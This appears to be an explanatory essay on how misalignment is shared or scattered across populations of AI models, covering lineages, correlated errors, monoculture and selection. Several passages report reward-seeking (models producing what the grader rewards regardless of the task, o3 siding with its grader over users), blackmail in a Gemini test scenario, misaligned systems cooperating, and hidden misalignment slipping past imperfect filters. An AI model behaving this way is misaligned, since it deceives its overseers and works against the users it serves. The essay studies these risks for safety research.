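# Random and systematically correlated misalignment in populations of AI systems

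## Random and shared misalignment: the basic distinctions

An AI system is misaligned when the values it acts on differ from those its developers or users intended. "Values" here means just what the system's behaviour consistently favours. An AI population is all the AI systems acting in some setting: models, their versions and every running copy. When many members of a population are misaligned, it matters whether they err in different directions or in the same one.

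Suppose a thousand banks each use an AI agent to decide on loans, and the developers intended the agents to consider only an applicant's ability to repay. In one case, each agent's values have shifted slightly in a different way, so one is a little too strict, another is too lenient, and another favours homeowners. In the other case, all the agents' values have shifted in the same way and by the same amount, so they all mark down people who have recently changed jobs. An auditor who examined a single agent might find an error of the same size in either case. But an applicant rejected by one bank for having a new job may well get a loan from another if the agents' errors differ, and will be rejected by every bank if the errors are shared.

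### Copies, descendants and evolutionary terms

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run as many copies, called instances, as their computers allow. If the thousand loan agents are instances of one model, they share its values, apart from whatever their separate instructions and conversations add.

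Developers usually build new models from existing ones. They either fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller body of data, or use distillation, training a new model to imitate an older one's outputs. The models and copies that descend from one ancestor in these ways make up a lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the simplest kind of lineage as a tree. Its root is a model that has not been fine-tuned, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose parameters were the starting point for its training. Two models with the same parent are siblings.

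Real lineages can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, are related. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants in a tree five generations deep. Only two of its eighteen direct children, both fine-tuned versions, had children of their own.

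Developers also eventually replace old models with newer ones. Evolutionary terms apply to AI models because they are copied, changed and replaced. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list the ingredients of evolution as replication, heredity, variation and selection. Copying a file provides replication and heredity, fine-tuning provides variation, and the choices of developers and customers provide selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds that, unlike in ordinary genetics, later models can inherit improvements that an earlier model learned. They can inherit learned mistakes in the same way.

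The analogy has limits. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that heritable variation does not arise by itself in modern AI systems, because many models are single fixed objects that produce no variants until somebody makes some. Researchers also disagree about how far evolution in the full sense has begun. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the criteria and control the copying, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close the dangerous kind is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, which can easily miss a rare catastrophic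 failure.

The breeder setting is enough to produce shared misalignment, whichever side of that argument is right. A thousand banks can end up with the same model because they all buy it, without any AI system having to copy itself.

### What changed the values, and how alike they ended up

Values in a population of AI systems can change through drift or directional selection. Drift, in the biologist's sense, is change by chance, with no tendency towards any particular value. In AI it comes from the random numbers from which training starts, the order of the training data, and the few odd cases in a small fine-tuning set. Directional selection keeps or copies systems with certain traits more often, and so moves the population's average in one direction. If banks renew only the agents whose loans show the fewest defaults in the first year, strict agents will become more common, whether or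 not anybody wanted that. Training models on a shared score pushes each model's values in a similar way without any copying, so it counts as selection here.

The literature also uses "drift" in other senses. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses "goal drift" for any case where a system's goal differs from the one people intended and the system is not hiding the difference. In Young's example, the owner of an AI gardener wants native plants in a natural arrangement, but the system plants imported tulips in hexagons and openly explains why. This definition does not require the difference to arise by chance. Laufer and colleagues move further from the biological meaning and use "drift" for change that runs mostly in one direction.

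Chance or selection can change AI systems' values, and either can leave the systems similar to one another or different, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Systems end up different | Systems end up alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance** | Each bank fine-tunes its own agent on a small file of old cases, and each agent picks up different accidents from its file. | One model acquires an accidental bias against job-changers, and a thousand banks install copies of it. |
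| **Selection** | Mortgage lenders keep their strictest agents and payday lenders their most lenient, so the two groups move apart. | Every lender keeps the agents with the fewest early defaults, and after some rounds all of them are too strict. |

An error that arises by chance in training one model can be shared by every model copied from it. This resembles the founder effect in biology, where chance determines which traits a new population inherits from its few founders. With AI models the effect can be total, because the copies are exact. The ancestor's error might average zero over all the ways its training could have turned out, but once training is over, every copy carries the one error that resulted. The correlation between the copies' errors, written ρ, is therefore 1, meaning that the errors always move together, and the banks' thousand agents all share the result of a single random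 draw.

When a thousand agents share a fault, some selection pressure may have favoured it, but inheritance from a common ancestor explains it just as well. The difference matters to anyone investigating the failure because replacing the ancestor fixes a fault that arose there by accident, whereas a fault favoured by selection would return.

Selection keeps systems different only if its criteria vary from place to place. A single criterion usually makes them more alike, and *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* notes that natural selection alone makes a population more homogeneous over time.

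### Common shift and scatter

Two quantities describe a population's misalignment, whatever its cause. The common shift, which statisticians call bias, is the distance between the population's average values and the intended ones. The scatter, which they call variance, is the spread of the individual systems around that average.

Four loan agents are enough to illustrate both random and shared misalignment. Each agent's deviation is the number of points by which it sets the pass mark too high (positive) or too low (negative).

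| Population | Deviations | Common shift | Scatter | Average squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | −2, −2, +2, +2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | +1, +1, +3, +3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In every row, the average squared deviation equals the square of the common shift plus the scatter. Individual agents in the scattered and shifted populations are therefore equally far from the target on average. The populations differ in how their decisions come to affect the world.

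Under pooled action, someone averages the systems' outputs or puts them to a vote before anyone acts on them. If a bank sends each application to all four agents and averages their pass marks, the average is exactly the intended mark for the scattered four but still 2 points too strict for the shifted four. In most real populations, the errors are partly shared, and the benefit of averaging depends on how strongly they correlate.

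Under separate action, each system acts on its own, and nobody averages their decisions. Every applicant therefore meets an agent that is 2 points off, whether the population is scattered or shifted. A creditworthy person rejected by a strict agent gains nothing when a lenient agent elsewhere approves someone who will default. Sometimes, though, the errors still offset each other in the total. The amount of credit in the economy may come out about right under the scattered agents and too low under the shifted ones, even though each agent decided by itself. If applicants can shop around, scatter gives honest applicants a second chance but also lets fraudsters find the most lenient agent.

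The same two quantities can be used to interpret a family tree of models. Suppose each child model equals its parent plus a change *s* shared by all siblings and an independent random change with variance σ². The expected squared distance from child to parent is *s*² + σ². Between two siblings it is 2σ², because the shared change cancels. Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent exactly when *s*² is larger than σ². If children changed only at random, each would be closer to its parent than to its siblings.

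Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models on Hugging Face resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. Licences also tended to change in one direction. A child's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of cases, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering that ran broadly from restrictive to permissive. Random changes would have fitted such an ordering about half the time.

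The traits are entries in each model's public record, such as its licence, languages and task. None of them is a value in the sense that matters for alignment, and the researchers compared the wording of the records, so the formula applies only loosely. Still, the finding shows that thousands of developers who never consulted one another can change their models in the same direction. This may be partly because they share tools. About 30% of the derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues trace to common software packages.

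### Hubinger's homogeneity argument

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case that advanced AI systems will be alike in their alignment. MIRI's newsletter summarised the claim as saying that the first AGI systems (systems with roughly the full range of human abilities) are likely to be very similar to each other. Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side, and that all systems will instead be either aligned or misaligned to about the same degree.

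The reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so an organisation that has trained one can afford to run many copies, and will fine-tune it for new jobs rather than train another. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the system than to build a rival. The few that do build rivals, such as a government worried about depending on a foreign supplier, will imitate the method that already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will then use the existing systems to help build their successors, which tends to carry the alignment of one generation into the next. Less careful developers will be able to build advanced systems once costs fall, but Hubinger expected that by then their systems would be too far behind the leaders' to be an existential threat.

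If this is right, the alignment of the first advanced system largely determines the alignment of every later one. Developers could not count on releasing a flawed system, learning from its failures and doing better with the next, so they would have to make sure the first system was aligned when they built it.

The first objection in the comments was that "homogeneous" was unclear, and one commenter asked in what respect the systems would be alike. The commenter argued that the economic reasons suggest systems will share their algorithms, but have little bearing on the fine-tuning data, which will differ from task to task and which the commenter expected to affect alignment a good deal. The commenter still expected systems to be similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them so. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. He argued that once a system is general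 enough to do all the tasks, fine-tuning only directs it to one of them and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do what its users want.

Others doubted that imitators would copy the safety work along with the rest. If alignment costs money and contributes nothing to everyday performance, a competitor might skimp on it, and aligned and misaligned systems would then coexist. Hubinger thought that every builder would want an aligned system and that copying the existing approach would be the easiest and least risky way to get one. That seems fair for large, cautious organisations, but weaker for anyone who can obtain a finished model and fine-tune it cheaply. Another commenter asked what would stop somebody from turning an aligned system into a misaligned one. A further objection was that if developers can correct faults as they appear, later systems may not resemble the first. Hubinger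 answered that organisations often keep copying a method after its safety problems have come to light.

The objection most relevant to random and shared misalignment is about whether misaligned systems would have similar goals. Hubinger's claim, as stated, is about the degree of misalignment, and systems can be equally misaligned in opposite directions, as the scattered four in the table of loan agents are. Hubinger also predicted that the systems would find it easy to cooperate, which would be much easier if their wrong goals were similar. One commenter asked why the goals would be similar. Another supposed that when training fails to instil the intended goal, the resulting goal is more or less random, so systems from separate training runs would seldom share one.

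Hubinger disagreed, arguing that copies and fine-tuned descendants of a model inherit its goals. For systems trained separately but by the same basic method, Hubinger pointed to inductive biases, the tendency of a training process to favor some solutions over others, usually simpler or faster ones. The resulting goals would look random to people but differ little between training runs, because each run would have the same biases.

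Neither side had measurements. Comparing copies or fine-tuned descendants of the same model cannot settle the disagreement, because their shared ancestor would make them agree on either view. The informative test is to compare models trained from scratch, with different random starting points or by different companies. Their errors should resemble each other far more than chance allows if Hubinger is right, but not if the commenters are.

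## When independent errors cancel out and when they do not

Random errors rarely balance as neatly as those of the four scattered loan agents. How close an average comes to the target depends on the number of systems and how strongly their errors correlate.

### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose a bank averages the marks of N agents. Each agent's deviation has variance σ², and any two agents' deviations have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum consists of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N², so

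variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N].

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for yes-or-no votes. If each vote is right with probability p, then σ² is p(1−p).

Each agent's deviation is the sum of a part that all the agents share, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². The variance of the average is ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/N. As N grows, the private parts largely cancel and the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first term does not change, because averaging leaves the shared part intact. If the training method also shifts every agent's mark by a fixed amount μ, the expected squared error of the average is μ² plus this variance, and adding agents does not reduce μ either.

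With N independent agents, the variance of the average would be σ²/N. Asking how many independent agents would give the same variance as the correlated ones yields the effective number of independent systems:

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3 effective votes, so a bank that pays for 1,000 agents gets the averaging benefit of three or four independent ones. Adding more agents cannot raise the total above 1/ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics and gives 2.6 effective votes for eight attempts at the same correlation, so the other 992 agents add only about 0.7.

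| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 systems | Effective number, 1,000 systems | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice among ten systems, but it wastes nine tenths of a thousand.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources with normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Correlations of this size also occur in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.21 for a different set of ten.

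Shared errors are also harder to detect. An auditor who compares the agents only with one another should expect to find a variance of (1−ρ)σ², which comes from the private part of their errors alone. At ρ = 1 the agents agree perfectly, however wrong they are. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people who oversee groups of similar agents may therefore mistake a shared failure for corroboration. Detecting a shared error requires an outside standard, such as the repayment records of applicants whom the agents would have rejected.

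### One failure, a majority or all at once

Averages are suitable for quantities like pass marks, but many failures are all-or-nothing, and their harm depends on how many systems fail together. Suppose 20 systems each fail with probability 0.05.

| Harm occurs if | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| at least one fails | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| a majority (11 or more) fails | about 5 in ten billion | 0.05 |
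| all 20 fail | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 0.05 |

The first entry is 1 − 0.95²⁰. The expected number of failures is one in both columns, because correlation changes how failures cluster but not how often each system fails. Under perfect correlation, all 20 systems fail together 5% of the time, and none fails otherwise.

Independence protects against some harms and makes others more likely. If 20 agents hold the same secret and a single leak does all the damage, a leak is about thirteen times as likely with independent agents as with identical ones. If the 20 are instead monitors watching a trading system, and any one of them can stop it, independence makes it almost impossible for all of them to miss the same bad trade. But if each monitor also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, independent monitors will halt trading without cause on 64% of days.

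The effect of correlation on expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure adds the same harm, correlation makes no difference to the expected total. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, because each one makes the others harder to repair, the expected harm is 1.95 units with independent failures and 20 with perfectly correlated ones. If the first failure causes most of the harm, correlation reduces the expected total.

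Bank regulators face a version of this problem. A bank lowers its own risk of failure by spreading its money over many assets, but banks that all spread their money in the same way can fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2011 study by Nicholas Beale and colleagues, examines the conflict between what individual banks prefer and what keeps the system stable when regulators care especially about avoiding multiple failures. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), making each bank safer may make the whole system more dangerous. The same could happen if every bank bought the loan agent with the best record, because each bank would make fewer errors but all the banks would make the remaining errors at the same time.

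Whether diversification helps can also depend on rare events. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013) found that diversification in a network model became harmful once about 2% of shocks came from a distribution in which very large shocks were common. A regulator who had watched such a system only in ordinary times could easily conclude, wrongly, that diversification made it safer.

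### Failures with a common cause

Real systems usually fall between full independence and perfect correlation. To estimate how much a backup pump or a second sensor helps, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ, so β is the fraction of the component's failures that have a common cause. It assumes that a common cause disables every component.

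With β = 0.1, a tenth of each system's 0.05 failure probability is shared. The probability that all 20 systems fail together is therefore at least 0.005, and the same lower bound holds for 200 or 2,000 systems. The probability that a majority fails is also about 0.005, roughly ten million times the figure for independent systems. The probability of at least one failure falls only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

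Changing the voting rule does not help either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, with three sensors of which two must agree. In both cases, the average probability that the sensors fail when needed includes the same term, βλτ/2, where λ is now the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed until the next test, and τ is the time between tests. Engineers can shrink this term by making components more reliable, making them less alike, or testing more often, provided the tests would reveal the fault.

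Rausand and Lundteigen look for what might make components fail together by separating the root cause, such as a design error, from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. Their coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures and maintenance staff. A thousand loan agents fine-tuned from one model share most of these. Values of β from a standard industrial checklist run from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process sensor signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. The checklist was made for industrial equipment, and Rausand and Lundteigen report that critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary, so these values can't be used to choose β for language models.

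The beta-factor model also shows how the effective number can mislead. In the example with β = 0.1, the correlation between two systems' failures is slightly under 0.1, which makes the 20 systems equivalent to about seven independent ones for averaging. But a majority of seven independent systems would fail about 2 times in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for a majority of the 20 systems. All seven would fail together less than once in a billion.

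A different kind of dependence gives different odds of widespread failure at almost the same correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each system's success as depending on a hidden score, part of it shared by all systems and part private to each. A system fails when its score falls too low. If each system fails 5% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.3, the failures themselves again have a correlation of about 0.1. In a very large population, the majority fails about 13 times in 10,000. The chance that every system fails falls towards zero as the population grows, because some systems have private parts high enough to offset even a very low shared part. Estimating how likely the worst case is therefore requires records of how often many systems failed at once, since the correlation alone doesn't determine it.

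### What cancellation requires

For opposite errors to cancel, somebody must usually pool the outputs before acting on them. The systems must also have similar influence, and the harms must be able to offset each other.

Competition can sometimes cancel out independent errors even when no one averages the estimates. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, studied a market in which many colleges agree on what makes a good student, but each estimates every student's quality with its own independent error. A student who applies to many colleges needs only one to overrate them, so the largest overestimates matter most. If large errors are rare enough, every student's highest estimate is inflated by about the same amount, so the market still admits only the best students. If large errors are common, this inflation varies so much between students that it outweighs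 differences in quality, and the market admits students completely at random.

Unequal influence weakens averaging even when the errors are independent. If system i has a share wᵢ of the total influence, the variance of the weighted average is σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)Σwᵢ²]. Suppose one of a thousand independent systems has half the influence and the others divide the rest equally. Then Σwᵢ² is about 0.25, so averaging the thousand systems reduces the variance only about as much as averaging four systems with equal influence. If the largest system has 90% of the influence, the equivalent number is about 1.2.

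A system's influence may also depend on its error. If the two lenient agents among the scattered four attract three quarters of the borrowers, the average pass mark across loans is 1 point too low, even though the agents' deviations still average zero. The formula above does not cover this case because it assumes each system's influence is fixed before the errors occur.

Even when a population's errors average to zero, they do harm if they cannot make up for one another. If a hospital gives one patient twice the right dose and another patient none, the average dose is correct but both patients get the wrong one. Timing also matters, because an agent that keeps too many records does not restore the ones that another agent has already deleted. More broadly, if any departure from the intended values does damage, variation among agents is harmful even when the average departure is zero.

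### When a better shared algorithm makes decisions worse

In the examples so far, a shared error is harmful when many systems fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is better than the alternatives.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total quality of the two people hired.

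The loss comes from the second firm's choice. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it instead makes a fresh ranking of equal accuracy, it gets that ranking's first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under many common assumptions about ranking errors, the first choice of a fresh ranking is better on average than the second choice of the algorithm's ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. After choosing its favourite, the committee may do better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates again than to hire the runner-up from the first meeting.

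The proof builds on this advantage. Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm, and the algorithm is just accurate enough that the firm would do equally well with it or with a human evaluator. The algorithm must then be more accurate than the human evaluators, because it has to make up for the disadvantage of both firms using the same one. If the rival switched to a human evaluator, the firm would do better, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if they both used human evaluators than if they both used the algorithm. But if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm does best to use it whatever the other does. The firms then make worse hires because a better tool became available, much as opening a new road can slow everyone's journey when all the drivers take it.

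The size of the loss varies. In an example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that welfare was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of error. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In one example with 15 candidates and more frequent extreme errors, a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is accurate enough, its advantage outweighs the loss from sharing.

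*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The loss in ordinary hiring may well be small, but the paper leaves open how large it can be in other models of monoculture. The result still matters for judging AI systems, because testing one system at a time would show only that the algorithm is better than the human evaluators.

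### Whether developers can make errors independent

Developers might try to reduce shared errors by training several models and giving each firm a different one. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how far this can work when all the models learn from the same data. For models that sort cases into two classes, they measured how often all k models get the same case wrong. This rate matters to a loan applicant who can try k banks but needs only one approval.

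Whether errors cancel out depends on their source. Suppose one creditworthy applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, such as people returning from long work abroad, and the models train on a shared sample of a thousand applicants. The sample contains nobody from the group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Then the training data contains no evidence that such people repay, and all the models may reject them, however many models there are.

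This risk falls with more data but not with more models. With t times as much data, the probability of missing the group is about e⁻ᵗ, so reducing it to one in a thousand takes about seven times the original sample, and one in a million about fourteen times. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to push the probability of joint failure below γ.

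Other errors come from the random numbers used in training. Another run on the same data might then get the case right, so training several models with fresh random numbers can help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for "replicable" learning methods, which usually give the same answer on different samples as long as the random numbers stay the same. Because the sample hardly affects the answer, the random numbers must largely determine it, so each model trained with new ones has another chance of being right.

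Let q be the probability that a single model gets a given case wrong, and r the probability that its answer changes with the sample. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √r of samples, the probability that all k models fail is at most (2q + √r)ᵏ. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the probability that five models all fail is at most 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, on at least 90% of samples. q must be below one half because a method that is wrong under most random numbers will stay wrong when developers run it again.

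Replicable methods need a lot of data, so when only a few models are needed, Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on a separate part of the data. Each model may then be less accurate, but the models' errors become independent. For two models, they cite an earlier theorem, which implies that training on separate halves can give a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all the data and using it twice. The theorem assumes that some available model would classify every case correctly. There may be no such model for human values, and developers may also disagree about which answers are correct.

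Splitting the fine-tuning data among models does not remove errors they inherit from a shared base model. Suppose one base model in twenty has a flaw that makes every model fine-tuned from it fail on a certain case, and the rest cause no failures. If 20 developers each choose a base model independently, all 20 models fail together with probability 0.05²⁰. If the developers all use the same base model, the probability is 0.05. Repeating the fine-tuning will not generally repair the flaw.

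## How selection and common ancestry give scattered values one direction

Copying can spread one accidental error through a whole lineage. Selection can go further and give separate lineages the same error.

### Drift within and between lineages

Suppose each of 20 banks has ten loan agents, five of them 2 points too strict and five 2 points too lenient. In each round, every bank replaces all ten with new copies, picking at random which old agent to copy each time. No bank favors either kind, but the number of strict agents in a bank still goes up and down by chance. Once a bank's agents are all strict or all lenient, it has none of the other kind left to copy, so its agents stay that way.

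Each round removes, on average, 1/N of the scatter within a bank of N agents. Each bank here has 10 agents, so the expected scatter within it falls from 4 to about 0.5 after 20 rounds. The average across the banks does not tend to move, because a bank is as likely to end up strict as lenient. Scatter within banks is replaced by scatter between them. Agents in the same bank eventually make the same error, while agents in different banks err independently. Averaging over all 200 agents then reduces error only as much as averaging over 20 independent ones.

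If each round of fine-tuning gives every lineage an independent random change in values with variance σ², the expected squared distance between two lineages grows by 2σ² per round, so the lineages drift apart. Within a lineage, copying repeatedly replaces some members with duplicates of others, which keeps their values close together.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small open model 60 times, letting it score its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet all 60 ended up different. One model became a party loyalist, others claimed to have feelings, and another praised its own drafts as deserving full marks. The resulting models were largely consistent with themselves. Training reinforced whatever answers a model happened to score highly, so the differences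 were not pure drift, but the runs shared no outside standard to make them converge. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project.

### How selection moves separate lineages the same way

Now suppose the banks copy strict agents more often, because strict agents' loans show fewer early defaults. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for the effect of such a preference on a population. If *s* is an individual's trait and *w* is the number of copies it leaves, divided by the population's average number, then

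change in the average of *s* = Cov(*w*, *s*).

The four scattered loan agents have deviations of −2, −2, +2 and +2. If each strict agent leaves 1.5 copies on average and each lenient one 0.5, the covariance between deviation and number of copies is 1. The next generation has three strict agents for every lenient one, so its average deviation rises from 0 to 1, an increase equal to the covariance. The scatter falls from 4 to 3, and the average squared deviation is still 1² + 3 = 4, so a typical agent is no further from the target than before. Selection has converted part of the scatter into a common shift without changing any individual agent.

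Every bank with the same preference gets the same shift, even if the banks have never exchanged a model. Drift also produces a covariance in any one bank, since strict agents sometimes leave more copies by chance, but this covariance varies in sign from bank to bank and averages to zero.

The short form of the equation assumes that copies inherit the trait exactly. Price's full version has a second term for changes during copying, which matters if fine-tuning itself tends to shift the trait in one direction. Once all the agents are strict, the covariance is zero and the average stops changing until somebody introduces new variants.

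The same equation applies within a single training run. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed this for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The population is the model's possible answers, and *w* is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Any trait that high-scoring answers tend to have will become more common, even if the trait doesn't affect the score. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

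They tested it by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. In the final tests, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time were almost unaffected by them. The covariances, summed step by step, matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

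The reward was the same throughout, so a shared reward is not enough to give separate lineages a shared direction. The training data must also link the trait to success in the same way. Companies that all reward correct answers could produce models with quite different habits if their data differ. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as an account of past changes. It cannot forecast a training run, because the covariance changes as the model does.

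### Why varied training may favour the same strategy everywhere

Some strategies might score well on almost any company's data. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and produces it, regardless of the task's purpose. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

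Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in ten rounds, whereas a strategy that works on all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. The general strategy may therefore prevail even if it was much rarer at the start. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model. In that model, more varied training could compensate for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the boundary between reward-seeking prevailing and not prevailing was close to a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities.

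If this is right, broad training could make models from different companies more alike in their faults, because it would push them all towards the same general strategy, whereas narrow training would teach each company's model its own tricks. The prediction depends on the models using the general strategy at least occasionally at the start, since training cannot reinforce what a model never does. The general strategy must also score nearly as well on each task as the specialised tricks.

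Experiments have given mixed results on whether training does this to real models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run sided more with their grader than earlier versions did when the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or developers. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently.

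### How an imperfect filter creates a common shift

Developers can also apply selection unintentionally when they look for misaligned systems and correct the ones they find. If they overlook some errors more often than others, the corrections push the population towards the errors they overlook.

Suppose a bank starts with many agents exactly on target. In each round, fine-tuning makes 5% of the on-target agents 2 points too strict and another 5% 2 points too lenient, so the random changes are balanced. The bank's auditors look for defaults, which lenient agents cause, so they find those agents and restore them to the target. Strict agents turn away people who would have repaid, but this leaves no record, so the auditors don't correct them. After 50 rounds, 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ or about 92% of the agents are too strict, and the common shift is 1.85 points.

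Without any auditing, more than 99% of the agents would be off target by then, but half would be too strict and half too lenient, so the common shift would be zero. The auditors have slightly reduced the number of faulty agents and given nearly all the remaining faults the same direction. Other banks' agents will shift the same way if their auditors also look only at defaults, even if the banks use unrelated models. If each bank's auditors overlook a different kind of error, the population will remain scattered.

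Imperfect filters are common in practice. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report work at Google DeepMind on fine-tuning with example answers, often written by another model that acts as the teacher. They found that removing the examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. In one version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in an artificial test scenario both came largely from the teacher. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed these traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Students of the same teacher share a common ancestry, so they can inherit the same faults through examples that look harmless and pass the filter.

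In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal used two simulations to study how quickly hidden misalignment might build up. They were examining what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if people keep using fixed, unreliable tests to select for apparent alignment. The hypothesis rests partly on the argument that aligned values are unusually specific, so random changes will tend to move a system away from them.

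The first simulation began with 10,000 aligned agents. Each had a random probability of drifting into misalignment at any step and a random detectability, which determined how easily developers could catch it. Selection removed the agents that developers caught. Alignment declined more slowly than Clymer and colleagues expected, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as much alignment is lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

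The decline slows because selection also favors agents that are less prone to drift. Agents that drift quickly soon become misaligned, and developers catch many of them. Those still aligned after many steps are mostly slow drifters. In the simulation, the expected time until an agent drifted rose linearly with the number of steps.

The same effect appears in a simpler case, where the initial drift probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average drift probability among agents that have not drifted after *t* steps is then 1/(*t* + 2). If the developers catch 90% of the agents that drift and replace them with copies of agents that are still aligned, about 52% of the population is still aligned after 1,000 steps. If every agent instead has a drift probability of exactly 5%, less than 1% is still aligned by then, because there are no slower drifters to select.

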